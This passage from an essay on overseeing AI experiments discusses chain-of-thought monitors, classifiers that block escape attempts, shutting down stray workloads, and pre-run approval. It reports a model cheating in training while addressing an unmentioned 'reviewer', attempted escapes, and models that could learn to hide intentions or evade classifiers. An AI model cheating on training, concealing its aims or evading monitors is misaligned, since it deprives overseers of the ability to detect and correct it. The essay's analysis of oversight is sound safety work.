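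It is unclear how much monitors miss. An earlier OpenAI system for watching internal coding agents flagged every case that employees had reported, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter objected that matching employee reports is a weak test because it doesn't show how the monitor would handle an attack designed to evade it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how often the system missed problems in open-ended use.

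This is difficult partly because these monitors read the model's chain of thought, which doesn't always reveal the model's real aims. Fortune raised this problem with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and he said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

Anthropic's classifier for internal cyber evaluations blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, then ends the task. This is a substantial advantage over a monitor that detects a problem only after the action has run. OpenAI's guide for customers who build on its models, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already be complete when the company's monitoring detects a problem, and that stopping the request doesn't undo it.

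A lab can sometimes undo the damage when it catches a problem late. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating while training Mythos Preview, including notes in which the model addressed a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. If the model had sent malicious code to strangers, restoring that copy would not have helped them.

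If a model earns less reward whenever the classifier blocks its actions during training, it may learn to evade the classifier. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive. Approval in advance doesn't create it, because the model gets no feedback from the approval.

Staff also have to find every workload they want to stop. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the family of models behind the incident, but it later found another version and shut that down on July 29. In November, it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and its *Safety* page lists the announcement.

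Monitoring doesn't fully replace approval, because a monitor needs a description of what the experiment permits. In AISI's July test, where internet access was intended, that description would have had to list the practice network as a legitimate target and rule out a real software maintainer. For this reason, Anthropic asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. Somebody has to write that scope before the run starts, and a review is a natural time to check it.

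### What review does apart from catching mistakes

Review could be worthwhile even if reviewers rarely catch anything. Explaining an experiment to a reviewer makes the researcher think through what could go wrong, and the approval records who made the decision.

Suppose the request form asks which real people or systems the model could reach, and what the researcher has told the model about them. A researcher at AISI answering this in July would probably have noticed that her prompt didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone. She could have fixed the prompt before the reviewer saw it. The reviewer would then have approved a safer experiment, with no record that the review had helped.

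The FCA's findings give this idea some indirect support. Firms that drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand a change had fewer incidents. Firms that managed risk as part of their daily work also had fewer incidents than those that considered it only occasionally. This suggests that thinking about risk helps, but that completing a form once at the beginning isn't enough.

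A named owner for the package service could have helped at OpenAI. Different people saw the message board in May, investigated the scan in June and handled the compromised server in July. An owner who received every report about the service would have had a much better chance of connecting them, and would also have had to explain why the tests could restart.

Approval can weaken responsibility as well. The researcher may assume that security has checked her experiment, while the approver relies on the researcher's description. If something goes wrong, each can blame the other. Forms also become routine, and a researcher in a hurry may copy last month's answers. To prevent this, the lab should make clear that the researcher is responsible for the accuracy of the plan and the approver for the decision to accept the risk.

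A lab could get most of these benefits without requiring anyone's approval. It could ask researchers to write half a page about the risks and name an owner, then let them start immediately. This would take little enough effort to use for many more experiments than a full review. It would not provide what DORA calls segregation of duties, which prevents one person from controlling a process from start to finish. Writing half a page won't stop a reckless or dishonest researcher, but needing a second person's approval might.

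The lab could test whether the half page is useful by recording how often researchers change their experiments while writing it. If 50 researchers complete it and none changes a prompt, a permission or a target, it probably isn't useful.
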